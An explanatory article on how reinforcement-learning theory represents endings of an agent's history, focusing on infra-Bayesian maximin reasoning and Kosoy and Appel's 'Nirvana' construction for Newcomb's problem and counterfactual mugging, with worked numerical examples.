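# Terminal outcomes in reinforcement learning, from shutdown to "Nirvana"

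## What does it mean for a reinforcement-learning agent's history to end?

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by acting. At each step the agent takes an action, its environment returns an observation, and a number called the reward measures how good that observation is. Much of the theory lets this exchange run forever, but real exchanges stop when a game finishes, a robot breaks, or an operator switches the system off. To include such endings, a theorist has to decide what value to assign them and how to represent them in the agent's beliefs. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts as Diffractor) began to publish in 2020, adds an imaginary ending called "Nirvana".

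### Actions, histories and value

The primer *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* explains the vocabulary with a bird that faces three levers. Stepping on a lever is an *action*, and whether seeds fall out is the *observation*. A *history* is the finite sequence of actions and observations so far. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation after every history and action. The three levers release seeds with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, whatever the bird did before, but the definition also allows a lever that releases seeds only if the bird did not use it last time.

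A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, possibly at random, after every possible history. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of every history. If the bird tosses a coin to choose between the first two levers, and the first lever gives no seeds with probability 0.1, then its history begins with "first lever, no seeds" with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

An environment of this kind responds to what the agent does, not to what it would have done in some other history. That assumption fails when the world contains something that predicts the agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of human drivers who anticipate an autonomous vehicle's driving style. Such a world is a *policy-dependent environment*, because its behaviour depends on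 the agent's whole policy.

To compare policies, a theorist has to add up rewards. Over an endless history a plain sum can come out infinite for good and mediocre policies alike, so the usual formula gives later rewards less weight:

$$U = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{n} r_n$$

Here $r_n$ is the reward at step $n$, between 0 and 1. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number below 1, and each step's reward is multiplied by one more factor of $\gamma$ than the previous step's. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^n$ sum to 1, so $U$ is a weighted average of the rewards and also lies between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy is the expected $U$. If a seed counts as a reward of 1, the bird's policy of always stepping on the first lever has an expected reward of 0.9 at every step, so its value is 0.9 for any $\gamma$.

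An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ that receives reward 1 on each of its first three steps and 0 ever after has a total of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271. The remaining weight, 0.729, falls on later steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that share rises to about 0.97, so a patient agent's total depends almost entirely on what comes after an early ending.

### Two ways to write an ending

The most direct way to represent an ending is to let the history stop. Textbooks do this for *episodic* tasks, such as games of Go, where each episode finishes and the next starts afresh. The total reward is then a finite sum, whereas *continuing* tasks need an infinite one. Machado, in lecture slides for a University of Alberta course, covers both with one notation by adding an *absorbing state*, which the agent never leaves and which gives the same reward forever. If that reward is 0, the infinite sum equals the finite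 one. Machado also allows a task to have an infinite horizon or a discount factor of 1, but not both, because an infinite undiscounted sum may not converge.

Suppose that after some history an environment gives one observation probability 0.6 and the only other observation 0.3. These sum to 0.9, and the missing 0.1 can be read as the probability that no further observation arrives. Such an incomplete assignment is called a *semimeasure*, and the missing probability is its *measure loss*. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines an agent's death both as measure loss and as entry into an absorbing death-state. It proves that a value-maximising agent treats the two as equivalent, provided the death-state's reward is 0.

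The proviso matters, because the theorist chooses that number. If the history ends after $T$ steps and the absorbing state repeats a reward $d$, the total is

$$U = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{n} r_n + \gamma^{T} d$$

For the agent above, with three rewards of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this gives 0.271 when $d = 0$ and about 0.64 when $d = 0.5$. If the agent could instead continue forever at a steady reward of 0.4, ending would be better only when $d$ is above roughly 0.18. The environment's probabilities are the same whatever the value of $d$, so they cannot determine which value is right. Representing the ending as a history that stops still requires this choice. As *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, anyone who interprets measure loss as death must assign utilities to finite histories, and assigning them nothing beyond the rewards already collected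 amounts to setting $d = 0$.

### Credal sets and the worst case

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* also considers interpreting the missing 0.1 as a defect of the predictor. On this reading, another observation will come, but the predictor has failed to distribute all of its probability among the possibilities. The paper reports no strong argument that measure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. If the loss is a defect, the 0.1 could belong to either observation or be split between them in any proportion, so the agent can conclude only that the first observation has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7.

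That interval is a simple *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets (*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, 2026). "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, here 0.6 and 0.7. "Convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members. Someone who considers both 0.6 and 0.7 possible, with no view on which is likelier, has no reason to exclude 0.65. The members have no weights. If they did, one could average them into a single distribution.

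Without weights, the agent can't average over the set, so it needs another rule for choosing a policy. Infra-Bayesianism uses *maximin*, which chooses the policy whose lowest expected value over the set is highest. Suppose a light turns green or red with probability ½ each, and the agent is unsure whether it is in environment A or B. If the light turns red, the agent has no choice to make and receives a reward of 0.8 in A or 0.2 in B. If it turns green, the agent must press a left or a right button. Left gives 0.2 in A and 1 in B, while right gives 1 in A and 0.3 in B.

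| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Lowest value | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left after green | 0.5 | 0.6 | **0.5** | 0.55 |
| Press right after green | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.575** |

A Bayesian agent that gives A and B equal weight presses right. A maximin agent presses left, because left guarantees 0.5 in either environment. Convexity requires adding the mixtures of A and B, but this doesn't change the maximin agent's choice. An action's value in a mixture lies between its values in A and B, so its lowest value is still the one in A or B.

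Kosoy and Appel call the minimum "Murphy" and picture it as an opponent who looks at the agent's policy and then picks the worst environment in the set. Murphy picks A against "left" and B against "right". The opponent is only an aid to intuition, and if the true environment is not the worst one, the agent does better than its guarantee. The picture shows that the selected environment depends on the policy, even though neither A nor B reacts to the policy, and the Nirvana construction relies on this dependence.

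Maximin can make an agent abandon its plan when it learns something. Suppose the light turns green, which is one of the two cases the plan allowed for. If the agent discards the red branch and applies maximin to what remains, "left" guarantees 0.2 and "right" guarantees 0.3, so it drops the plan it preferred a moment earlier. To fix this, Kosoy and Appel use the *a-measure* (short for affine measure), which pairs an unnormalised measure over histories with a constant. The measure records how probable each environment made the evidence, and the constant stores the value from histories that the evidence has ruled out. In the notation of Aryal and colleagues, the value of a reward function $f$ under an a-measure $(\lambda\mu, b)$ is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$, where $\mu$ is an ordinary probability distribution, $\lambda$ its scale and $b$ the constant.

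For the green light, $\lambda$ is 0.5 in both environments. The constant $b$ is 0.4 in A (half of 0.8) and 0.1 in B (half of 0.2). Pressing left then comes to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.5 in A and 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.6 in B. These figures match the table, and the agent keeps to its plan.

### What infra-Bayesianism is for

Infra-Bayesianism addresses learning in the *non-realizable* setting, where the true environment may be too complex to be among the agent's hypotheses. It lets a hypothesis describe the world only partially, as a credal set (or, more generally, a set of a-measures) that captures some regularity and leaves the rest open.

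*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows how an ordinary Bayesian learner can go wrong in such a world. The learner assumes it is watching a coin of unknown bias and starts by considering every bias equally likely. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with the run length doubling each time. After the four heads, the learner gives heads a probability of 2/3, but eight tails follow. It then gives tails a probability of about 0.65, but sixteen heads follow. More data never helps, because no hypothesis about a fixed bias comes close to the truth.

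One could add the doubling pattern to the hypotheses, but the post argues that no list can be long enough, because an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself, and the real world contains the agent along with much else. A reader objected in the comments that a learner can sometimes tell two hypotheses apart without being able to simulate either. For example, "the size of the graph's largest clique" and "the size of its largest independent set" are both infeasible to compute in general, but a single query about a fully connected graph shows which hypothesis is correct. The reply accepted the example but called such cases contrived, and argued that a class of hypotheses that people can write down and an agent can feasibly learn is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right for an agent acting in the open world, though the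 objection shows that complex individual hypotheses do not always make learning hard.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy illustrated the alternative with an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every second bit is 0. The matching credal set contains every distribution that makes those bits 0 with certainty, whatever it implies about the other bits, which may be uncomputable. The agent holds many such hypotheses and gives each a prior weight, as a Bayesian would, while Murphy chooses only among the distributions within each hypothesis.

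This arrangement also partly answers the complaint that a worst-case reasoner will be paralysed by fear. Suppose the agent in the table gives 5% weight to a further hypothesis under which anything may happen. The lowest value under that hypothesis is 0 for every policy, so it adds nothing to either row. The choice depends on the other 95%, and "left" still scores higher, at 0.475 to about 0.24. A hypothesis under which some policies limit the damage better than others would not cancel out, and with enough weight it would change the choice.

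### Endings that happen and an ending that does not

Death, shutdown and the end of an episode are events that occur in some histories and not in others. Evidence can make them more or less probable, and the reward $d$ that a theorist assigns to them represents how much such an ending is worth to the agent. Nirvana, by contrast, is an imaginary observation that Kosoy and Appel insert into certain environments, not a prediction that something will happen. It ends the history and counts as infinite reward or, in another version, as the maximal reward forever. A worst-case reasoner disregards an environment that leads to Nirvana if the set of environments contains a less rewarding alternative, because Murphy stands for the minimum over that set.

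A theorist can write either a real ending or Nirvana as an absorbing state with a chosen reward, but the reward serves a different purpose in each. The reward for a real ending determines how strongly the agent should seek or avoid it. Nirvana's reward is used to exclude environments from the calculation, and its size doesn't indicate how good it would be for an actual agent to stop.

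## What is Nirvana, and why is it added to an agent's beliefs?

Kosoy and Appel devised Nirvana for environments that contain a predictor of the agent. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. Omega, a being powerful enough to simulate the agent, offers it two boxes. A visible box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Omega, whose predictions are always right, has already predicted the choice and put the million in the closed box only if it predicted one-boxing.

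One-boxers therefore leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. But the closed box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either case. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, so it recommends two-boxing. Kosoy and Appel wanted an agent whose choice to one-box follows from beliefs that a reinforcement learner could hold.

### What ordinary environments leave out

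An ordinary environment responds only to the history and the latest action, not to the agent's policy. Writing Newcomb's problem in chronological order therefore requires two environments, one where the closed box is full before the agent chooses and one where it is empty, and neither connects the contents to the agent's choice. On AXRP, Kosoy explained that "Omega will predict what I do" is not a legitimate hypothesis in this format. The agent can only put both environments in its credal set, without specifying what Omega predicted.

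| Action | Box full | Box empty | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | **$1,000** |

An agent using maximin then takes both boxes, which guarantees $1,000. It rejects one-boxing because Murphy can pair that choice with an empty box, even though Omega never leaves the box empty for a one-boxer.

For this puzzle, the theorist could write a single environment that pays $1,000,000 after one-boxing and $1,000 after two-boxing, as if the choice itself filled the box. That doesn't work for *counterfactual mugging*, another game with Omega. Omega tosses a fair coin. After heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. After tails, Omega pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. An ordinary environment has no access to what the agent would have done in a history that did not occur, so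 the theorist needs a policy-dependent one.

Kosoy regards this as a special case of non-realizability. If the agent and Omega could each predict the other, a self-referential paradox would result. The agent's hypotheses therefore cannot include an exact model of Omega, and the agent must treat Omega's prediction as unknown.

### The construction

Kosoy and Appel's "Nirvana trick" turns one policy-dependent environment into a set of ordinary ones. Let $e(o \mid h, a, \pi)$ be the probability of observation $o$ after history $h$ and action $a$, when the agent's policy is $\pi$.

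1. List the agent's deterministic policies, meaning those that never randomise.
2. For each listed policy $\hat\pi$, make a copy of $e$ and fix $\hat\pi$ as the prediction. The copy then behaves as if the agent's policy were $\hat\pi$, whatever the policy really is, which makes it an ordinary environment.
3. Add a rule to each copy: if the agent ever takes an action that $\hat\pi$ doesn't prescribe, the next observation is Nirvana, in the version that counts as infinite reward.
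4. Put all the copies into one set and let the agent choose its policy by maximin.

With $N$ for Nirvana, the copy for $\hat\pi$ is

$$e_{\hat\pi}(o \mid h,a)=\begin{cases} e(o \mid h,a,\hat\pi) & \text{if } a=\hat\pi(h)\\ 1 \text{ for } o=N,\ 0 \text{ otherwise} & \text{if } a\neq\hat\pi(h)\end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent settles on some policy $\pi$. In the copy that predicts $\pi$, it obtains exactly what $\pi$ would earn in the original, policy-dependent environment. In a copy that predicts something else, any chance of acting against the prediction makes the expected value infinite, so Murphy avoids that copy. The lowest value over the set is then the value of $\pi$ in the original environment. By maximising this lowest value, the agent chooses as if it faced an environment that reacts to its policy, even though every member of the set is ordinary. (The argument has a gap where the agent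 would contradict the prediction only in a history that never occurs, as can happen when the boxes are transparent.)

Listing the policies quickly becomes impractical. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 2 deterministic policies for a one-step game, 8 for two steps and 128 for three. In Kosoy's description on AXRP, which doesn't need the list, Omega may write down any prediction and act on it, and if a later test shows the prediction to be false, the agent enters a state of infinite utility. The agent only needs to know where the game tests Omega's predictions, not how Omega arrives at them.

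### Newcomb's problem with Nirvana

Newcomb's problem has two deterministic policies, so the construction gives two environments. In one, Omega has predicted one-boxing and filled the closed box, and in the other, it has predicted two-boxing and left the box empty. These are the same two environments as before, except that a wrong prediction now leads to Nirvana.

| Action | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Lowest value |
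|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | ∞ | **$1,000,000** |
| Two-boxing | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The lowest value of one-boxing rises from $0 to $1,000,000, while that of two-boxing stays at $1,000, so the maximin agent one-boxes. Adding the mixtures that convexity requires doesn't change this, because any true mixture of the two environments gives both actions some chance of Nirvana and so infinite value. Murphy therefore never prefers a mixture. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an introductory post, uses $1 and $100 in the same example and also concludes that the agent one-boxes.

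A reader of that post asked whether the method was just evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the outcome one should expect on learning that one has taken it. An evidential agent that is certain Omega predicts correctly also one-boxes, without infinite rewards. The reply was that the two methods do agree on Newcomb's problem but differ on counterfactual mugging. Once the coin has landed heads, an evidential agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing, so it refuses to pay.

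With Nirvana, counterfactual mugging also has two environments, one where the agent is predicted to pay and one where it is predicted to refuse. If the agent's policy is to pay, the second environment has infinite value, because the coin lands heads half the time and the agent then contradicts the prediction. The policy's value therefore comes from the first environment, where paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,950. By the same reasoning, refusing is worth $0. An agent that updates with a-measures still pays after it has seen heads. In the environment where it is predicted to pay, the scale $\lambda$ is ½ and the constant $b$ holds $500,000 from the tails branch, so paying is still worth ½ × (−$100) + $500,000 = $499,950.

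Certainty about Omega could therefore exclude wrong predictions in Newcomb's problem, but it isn't enough to produce the right choice in counterfactual mugging, where the agent must also keep track of the branch that did not happen. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series that Kosoy and Appel now recommend over their own 2020 posts as an introduction, covers both problems in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*. There the agent faces each problem repeatedly and has to learn how it works.

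### Why the agent never reaches Nirvana

The infinite reward for proving Omega wrong gives the maximin agent no incentive to try, because Murphy chooses the environment in response to the agent's policy. If the agent plans to two-box, Murphy selects the environment where Omega predicts two-boxing, and the plan is worth $1,000.

Adding Nirvana stops Murphy from pairing an action with the wrong prediction, but it doesn't permanently remove either environment. The environment that predicts one-boxing is ruled out when the agent two-boxes, yet it still determines the outcome when the agent one-boxes.

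Kosoy said on AXRP that a state of infinite utility sounds odd but never conflicts with what the agent observes. By assumption Omega predicts correctly, so the agent never sees a false prediction and never gets evidence against the Nirvana rule. Kosoy and Appel later expressed this rule another way, with a false prediction leading to an empty set of probability distributions. An empty set means that nothing can happen next, and the minimum over it is infinity by convention.

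If Omega makes mistakes, the theorist has to represent them as ordinary chance events that don't lead to Nirvana. Suppose Omega predicts the agent's choice correctly but then, 1% of the time, fills the box when it meant to leave it empty, or the reverse. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. A one-boxer who finds an empty box has had bad luck, and the history continues, because Nirvana still depends on whether the agent's action matches Omega's prediction, not on what the box contains.

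The method fails if some policy can reach Nirvana in every environment in the set, which is why step 1 lists only deterministic policies. If the agent could toss a private coin to decide between one box and two, it would contradict Omega's prediction half the time, whichever choice Omega had predicted. Both environments would then have infinite value, so Murphy would have no finite alternative, and an agent using maximin would choose to toss the coin.

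Kosoy and Appel therefore treat randomising as an action like any other. A deterministic policy can choose to use a random number generator, but the generator is part of the environment. Omega then has to predict only whether the agent will use it, and the problem statement must specify what Omega puts in the box if the agent does. They also consider this approach more realistic, since a real generator can be biased, insecure or missing.

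### Why Nirvana needs worst-case choice

Suppose that an agent gives the one-boxing prediction probability $p$ and averages over the two environments:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{one-boxing:}\quad & p \times 1{,}000{,}000 + (1-p)\times\infty = \infty\\
\text{two-boxing:}\quad & p \times \infty + (1-p)\times 1{,}000 = \infty
\end{aligned}$$

For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, both actions are worth infinity, so the agent has no basis for choosing. If it is certain that Omega predicted one-boxing, it two-boxes, because it expects to reach Nirvana.

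Replacing infinity with a large finite number doesn't remove the averaging agent's incentive to pursue Nirvana. If Nirvana is worth $1 billion and $p$ is 0.9, one-boxing averages about $101 million and two-boxing about $900 million. The agent therefore two-boxes, betting that Omega is wrong so that it can collect the imaginary reward.

Best-case choice, the reverse of worst-case choice, works if a false prediction counts as minus infinity. The agent judges each action by its *highest* value over the set. Minus infinity is never the highest, so one-boxing scores $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. The result depends on which infinity is paired with which rule, as the table shows.

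| How the agent judges an action | A false prediction counts as +∞ | A false prediction counts as −∞ |
|---|---|---|
| By its lowest value | **One-boxes** ($1,000,000 against $1,000) | No preference (both −∞) |
| By its highest value | No preference (both +∞) | **One-boxes** ($1,000,000 against $1,000) |
| By its average, with 0 < *p* < 1 | No preference (both +∞) | No preference (both −∞) |

Combining worst-case choice with minus infinity would leave the agent with no reason to prefer any action, because Murphy would always pick the false prediction and every action would score minus infinity. The mistake is easy to make because a penalty seems the natural way to mark a forbidden outcome.

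### Does anything force worst-case reasoning?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the theory for a newsletter, objected that it doesn't seem to require the worst-case rule. As far as he could tell, best-case reasoning would give all the same results once the other parts were adjusted to match, and Kosoy confirmed that the best-case version handles Newcomb's problem. Shah suspected that the important step might be to stop averaging over the set, and that several rules could replace the average. He also doubted that risk aversion justified the worst-case rule, because human risk aversion is quite different from literal worst-case reasoning.

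Kosoy replied that the worst-case rule is meant to provide guarantees. If the true environment belongs to a hypothesis's set, the lowest value over that set is a lower bound on the agent's expected reward. For a class of hypotheses that an agent can learn, a sufficiently patient agent (with $\gamma$ approaching 1) is guaranteed at least the lower bound of whichever hypothesis is true. The highest value over the set is only an upper bound. In the earlier example of the light and the two buttons, a best-case agent presses right, and in environment B it gets only half of what pressing left guarantees.

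Best-case and worst-case choice agree on Newcomb's problem only because each action there leaves a single environment to consider, so the action's lowest and highest payoffs are the same. With more uncertainty, they can disagree. Suppose that Omega still fills the closed box for one-boxers, but the agent knows only that the prize is somewhere between $500 and $1,000,000. The worst-case agent two-boxes for a certain $1,000, because one-boxing might yield only $500. The best-case agent one-boxes because the prize might be $1,000,000, even though it could end up with $500.

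Kosoy's reply explains why a designer who wants guarantees would choose maximin, but it doesn't show that every reasonable agent must want a guarantee that could mean giving up nearly a million dollars. The prior over hypotheses reduces this loss. If the agent gives 50% weight to this vague hypothesis and 50% to one in which the prize is exactly $1,000,000, one-boxing scores ½ × $500 + ½ × $1,000,000 = $500,250, so the worst-case agent one-boxes.

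The prior matters in the same way for a worry that another reader raised. If the world may contain something hostile that needs energy to do harm, a worst-case reasoner might burn all the energy it could find so that nothing hostile could use it. Suppose one hypothesis allows harm in proportion to the available energy and another describes a normal world. Burning the energy is worth 0.3 under either, while carrying on as usual is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second. The agent burns the energy only if it gives the first hypothesis more than 70% weight.

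Kosoy also claimed that maximin can reproduce *minimax regret* if hypotheses may depend on the agent's utility function. Minimax regret is a rival rule that minimises how far the agent falls short of the best it could have done. Kosoy also claimed to have a theorem, unpublished at the time, that under mild assumptions virtually any guarantee a designer might want can be expressed as a maximin problem over a suitable hypothesis. If the theorem holds, a designer can get a different guarantee by changing the hypothesis and keeping maximin.

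Shah gave an example about risk aversion in which every second bit of a sequence comes from a fair coin and the rest come from another agent that seems to favour 1 slightly. A cautious person might place a small bet on 1 for one of the agent's bits, but a worst-case reasoner with no view about those bits would never bet. The reply was that the reasoner should also hold a more informative hypothesis about them, so that it would bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

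Kosoy added that an agent can also be cautious to varying degrees within a single hypothesis. With an ordinary credal set and utility linear in money, staking either everything or nothing on a single bet is always optimal, but with a set of a-measures, staking only part of the money can be optimal. Suppose an agent has $0.50 and may bet at even odds on whether a bit will be 1. Its set contains an a-measure with scale 3 on the outcome 0, another with scale 1 on the outcome 1, and their mixtures, all with $b = 0$. If it bets $x$ on 1, the two values are 3 × (0.5 − $x$) and 0.5 + $x$. The lower value is highest when the two are equal, at $x$ = 0.25, so the agent stakes half its money.

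Shah accepted the arithmetic but asked what fact about the world would make that set the right one. The set appeared to have been chosen to justify the bet, when the facts should determine the set and the set should determine the bet. Kosoy answered that a credal set expresses a definite claim, that the true distribution is one of its members, and guarantees a floor if the claim is true. A general set of a-measures expresses a graded claim, in which the floor depends on the true distribution. This explains what such a set means, but not how a designer should use the evidence to choose a scale of 3 rather than 2.

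## How good must Nirvana be?

In Newcomb's problem, every false prediction scored infinity, but a false prediction only has to score at least as high as a correct one for Murphy to gain nothing by choosing it. Kosoy and Appel could therefore also offer the finite version of Nirvana, which counts as reward 1, the highest ordinary reward, at every step from then on.

They worked out the infinite version first because it can represent more decision problems. They consider the finite version cleaner mathematically and closer to learning theory, but they warn that it can fail when Omega's prediction concerns a situation that is very unlikely to arise or lies far in the future.

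### A threshold for the finite version

Kosoy and Appel give this warning in words. The derivation below, which is not theirs, uses only the discounted sum of rewards to turn the warning into a checkable condition.

Suppose the agent's policy is fixed and there is no Nirvana rule. Let $\Delta$ be how much lower the policy's value is in a copy of the environment that predicts it incorrectly than in the copy that predicts it correctly. If $\Delta$ is zero or negative, Murphy gains nothing by choosing the false prediction, even without the Nirvana rule.

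Now suppose that the agent contradicts the false prediction at step $t$ with probability $p$. Without Nirvana, its rewards from step $t$ onwards would have had a weighted average of $w$, between 0 and 1. Those steps carry a total weight of $\gamma^t$. Nirvana raises their average from $w$ to 1, so it adds $p\,\gamma^t(1-w)$ to the policy's value, and Murphy gains nothing from the false prediction if

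$$p\,\gamma^{t}(1-w)\;\ge\;\Delta$$

The table uses $\gamma = 0.99$, $w = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.2$. Its last column gives $w + \Delta/(p\gamma^t)$, the reward per step that Nirvana would need to meet the condition exactly.

| Probability of contradiction, *p* | Step, *t* | Nirvana adds | At least 0.2? | Reward per step needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.72 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.07 | No | 1.99 |
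| 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 | No | 2.71 |

The second and third rows show the two cases in the warning, a distant prediction and an improbable one. With these figures, a contradiction that is certain to happen must come by step 91, and one at step 10 must have a probability of at least 0.44. A more patient agent discounts distant outcomes less, so at $\gamma = 0.999$ the amount in the second row rises to 0.41. Greater patience has little effect on the third row, where the amount can never exceed 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

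The finite version always works if the false prediction does all its harm after the agent has contradicted it. Even if the prediction had been correct, the agent could not have earned a reward of more than 1 at any of those steps, so Nirvana makes up the whole loss. Problems arise when Omega acts on its prediction before the agent's action tests it, or in histories where the prediction is never tested.

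Suppose Omega pays the agent in advance for pressing a button at step 200. If Omega predicts that the agent will press it, the agent receives about 0.73 per step until then and 0.5 afterwards, which comes to 0.70 in total. If Omega predicts that it won't, the agent receives 0.5 throughout. The agent can also decline at the start and receive a steady 0.6. Omega predicts correctly, so an agent that accepts and presses would get 0.70. With finite Nirvana, however, Murphy can choose the copy where Omega expects no press. Nirvana then adds only 0.067 to the 0.5, so the policy is worth 0.567. This is less than 0.6, so the maximin agent declines, whereas with infinite Nirvana it accepts.

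A larger finite reward would fix this example, since 2 per step is enough at step 200. But at step 2,000 the required reward is about 107 million per step, and it keeps growing as $t$ increases and as the contradiction becomes less likely. No finite reward is enough in every case, but an infinite reward is, provided that the agent has some chance, however small, of contradicting the false prediction.

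### What infinity does to the mathematics

Infinite reward causes a problem in a part of the theory that has little to do with Omega. Two different sets of a-measures can give the same lowest value for every reward function. To make such sets count as the same hypothesis, Kosoy and Appel add to each set all the points that could never lower its minimum. Some of these points assign a *negative* weight to certain histories, offset by the constant $b$.

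If a point has weight −0.1 on one history and a constant of 0.1, and that history is worth at most 1, the total is at least −0.1 × 1 + 0.1 = 0, so the constant offsets the negative weight. This holds even if the history ends in Nirvana at the start, provided Nirvana counts as reward 1 forever. If Nirvana's reward is infinite, the total is minus infinity, and no constant can offset that. Murphy would then choose that point whatever the agent did, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one policy over another.

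Kosoy and Appel prevent this by forbidding negative weight on Nirvana. They also considered a milder rule, requiring at least as much positive weight on Nirvana as negative, but found that it worked badly with updating. The ban requires small adjustments throughout their theory, and they say more than once that the finite version would avoid nearly all of them.

### Why the agent's policy must be deterministic

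The private coin that gives an agent infinite value in Newcomb's problem doesn't have to be fair. An agent that one-boxes all but one time in a million still has some chance of contradicting either prediction.

The finite version shrinks this error but doesn't remove it. Suppose a game pays 0.5 for either of two actions when Omega predicts correctly. An agent that tosses a fair coin matches any fixed prediction half the time and reaches Nirvana the other half, so its value is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0.75 in both copies. The extra 0.25 comes entirely from wrong predictions, which Omega would never make. Both versions therefore require excluding private randomisation.

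In a single ordinary environment, this restriction doesn't make the agent do any worse, because a policy that randomises is equivalent to drawing one deterministic policy at random and following it, and the average over such draws can't exceed the best of them. Against a *set* of environments, though, the restriction can lower the result the agent can guarantee. In the earlier example with the light and two buttons, pressing left guarantees 0.5 and pressing right guarantees 0.25. An agent that pressed left with probability 13/15 would get about 0.553 in both environments, more than either button guarantees.

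The agent can recover this benefit by using the external random-number generator that Kosoy and Appel allow. To model this, the theorist redefines an action as submitting a list of probabilities, such as "left 13/15, right 2/15", which the generator uses to select a button. The next observation reports both the selected button and what followed. Submitting the list is deterministic, so Omega can predict it.

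If the hypothesis implies that the generator is reliable, submitting that list is worth 0.553. If the hypothesis allows any bias at all, Murphy can pair environment B with a generator that always selects right. The list then guarantees only 0.25, and the agent does better to press left itself.

Kosoy and Appel give two examples, a robot with room only for a fast, insecure random number generator, and an opponent that can read the submitted probabilities but can't predict the generator's output. A theory that gives every agent a perfect private coin can't distinguish these cases.

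### Why a minimum tolerates infinity and an average does not

Agents that average run into trouble even with finite utilities if those utilities have no upper limit. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and evaluates outcomes by a utility function of everything it perceives. He assumed that the function has no upper bound, in the sense that a program can find perceptions whose utility exceeds any given number. The expected utility of any policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the function instead has no lower bound in the same sense, the expectation is either minus infinity or undefined, and if both bounds are missing, it is always undefined.

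For example, if environment number $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$ and yields utility $2^n$, each environment contributes 1 to the expected utility, and the sum over all of them is infinite. De Blanc also assumed that a program can compute a positive lower limit on each environment's probability from its description, so the probabilities can't shrink arbitrarily fast to offset growing utilities. He then constructed a sequence of environments, all consistent with what the agent has seen so far, whose utilities repeatedly overtake every computable function. Infinitely many of these environments contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum can't converge.

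If Nirvana had infinite value, an averaging agent would reach the same result in one step. An environment where the next observation is Nirvana, whatever the agent does, has a very short description. An agent that gives this environment any nonzero probability assigns infinite value to every policy.

A minimum, by contrast, ignores the members of a set where the policy's value is plus infinity, as long as the value is finite in at least one other. But a single member with value minus infinity makes the whole minimum minus infinity, which is why negative weight on Nirvana is so damaging while positive weight is harmless.

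Even with maximin, the agent still takes an expectation within each environment and averages over hypotheses with its prior. If a policy has infinite value under a hypothesis with 1% of the prior weight, the policy's overall value is infinite too. The minimum within each hypothesis must therefore be finite. Kosoy and Appel also keep ordinary rewards between 0 and 1. If those rewards were unbounded, the average over the prior could diverge just as it does in de Blanc's proof.

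### Later versions replace the reward with a contradiction

Appel later wrote that the Nirvana trick had looked like an odd hack that happened to work, but that it emerges by itself once the mathematics is put in its most elegant form. The fifth part of Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, covers the trick without using the word "Nirvana". It measures *loss* from 0 (best) to 1, so the worst case is the highest expected loss. When the agent acts against Omega's prediction, every possible next state has probability 0. The post interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction.

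Missing probability adds nothing to an expected loss, and zero is the best possible loss. A contradiction therefore counts as a perfect outcome, even though the definition includes no reward for it. This agrees with the empty-set version of the rule, because the minimum over an empty set is the top of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 1 instead of infinity.

On the bounded scale, the outcomes Murphy chooses between can differ only slightly. The post's version of counterfactual mugging has a $10,000 prize. Converted from losses to rewards, losing $100 counts as 0, breaking even as about 0.01 and winning the prize as 1. An agent that pays gets an average of 0.5 if Omega predicts it correctly. If Omega wrongly expects a refusal, the agent gets 1 for the contradiction after heads and about 0.01 for missing the prize after tails, an average of about 0.505. Murphy therefore prefers the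 correct prediction by only about 0.005.

If the coin landed heads with probability 0.4, the correct prediction would give 0.6 and the false one about 0.41, so Murphy would instead choose the false one and understate the value of paying. The agent would still pay, since refusing is worth only 0.01. Failing the threshold distorts a policy's value, but it changes the agent's choice only if the value of an alternative lies between the policy's true and distorted values, as the value of declining did in the button example.

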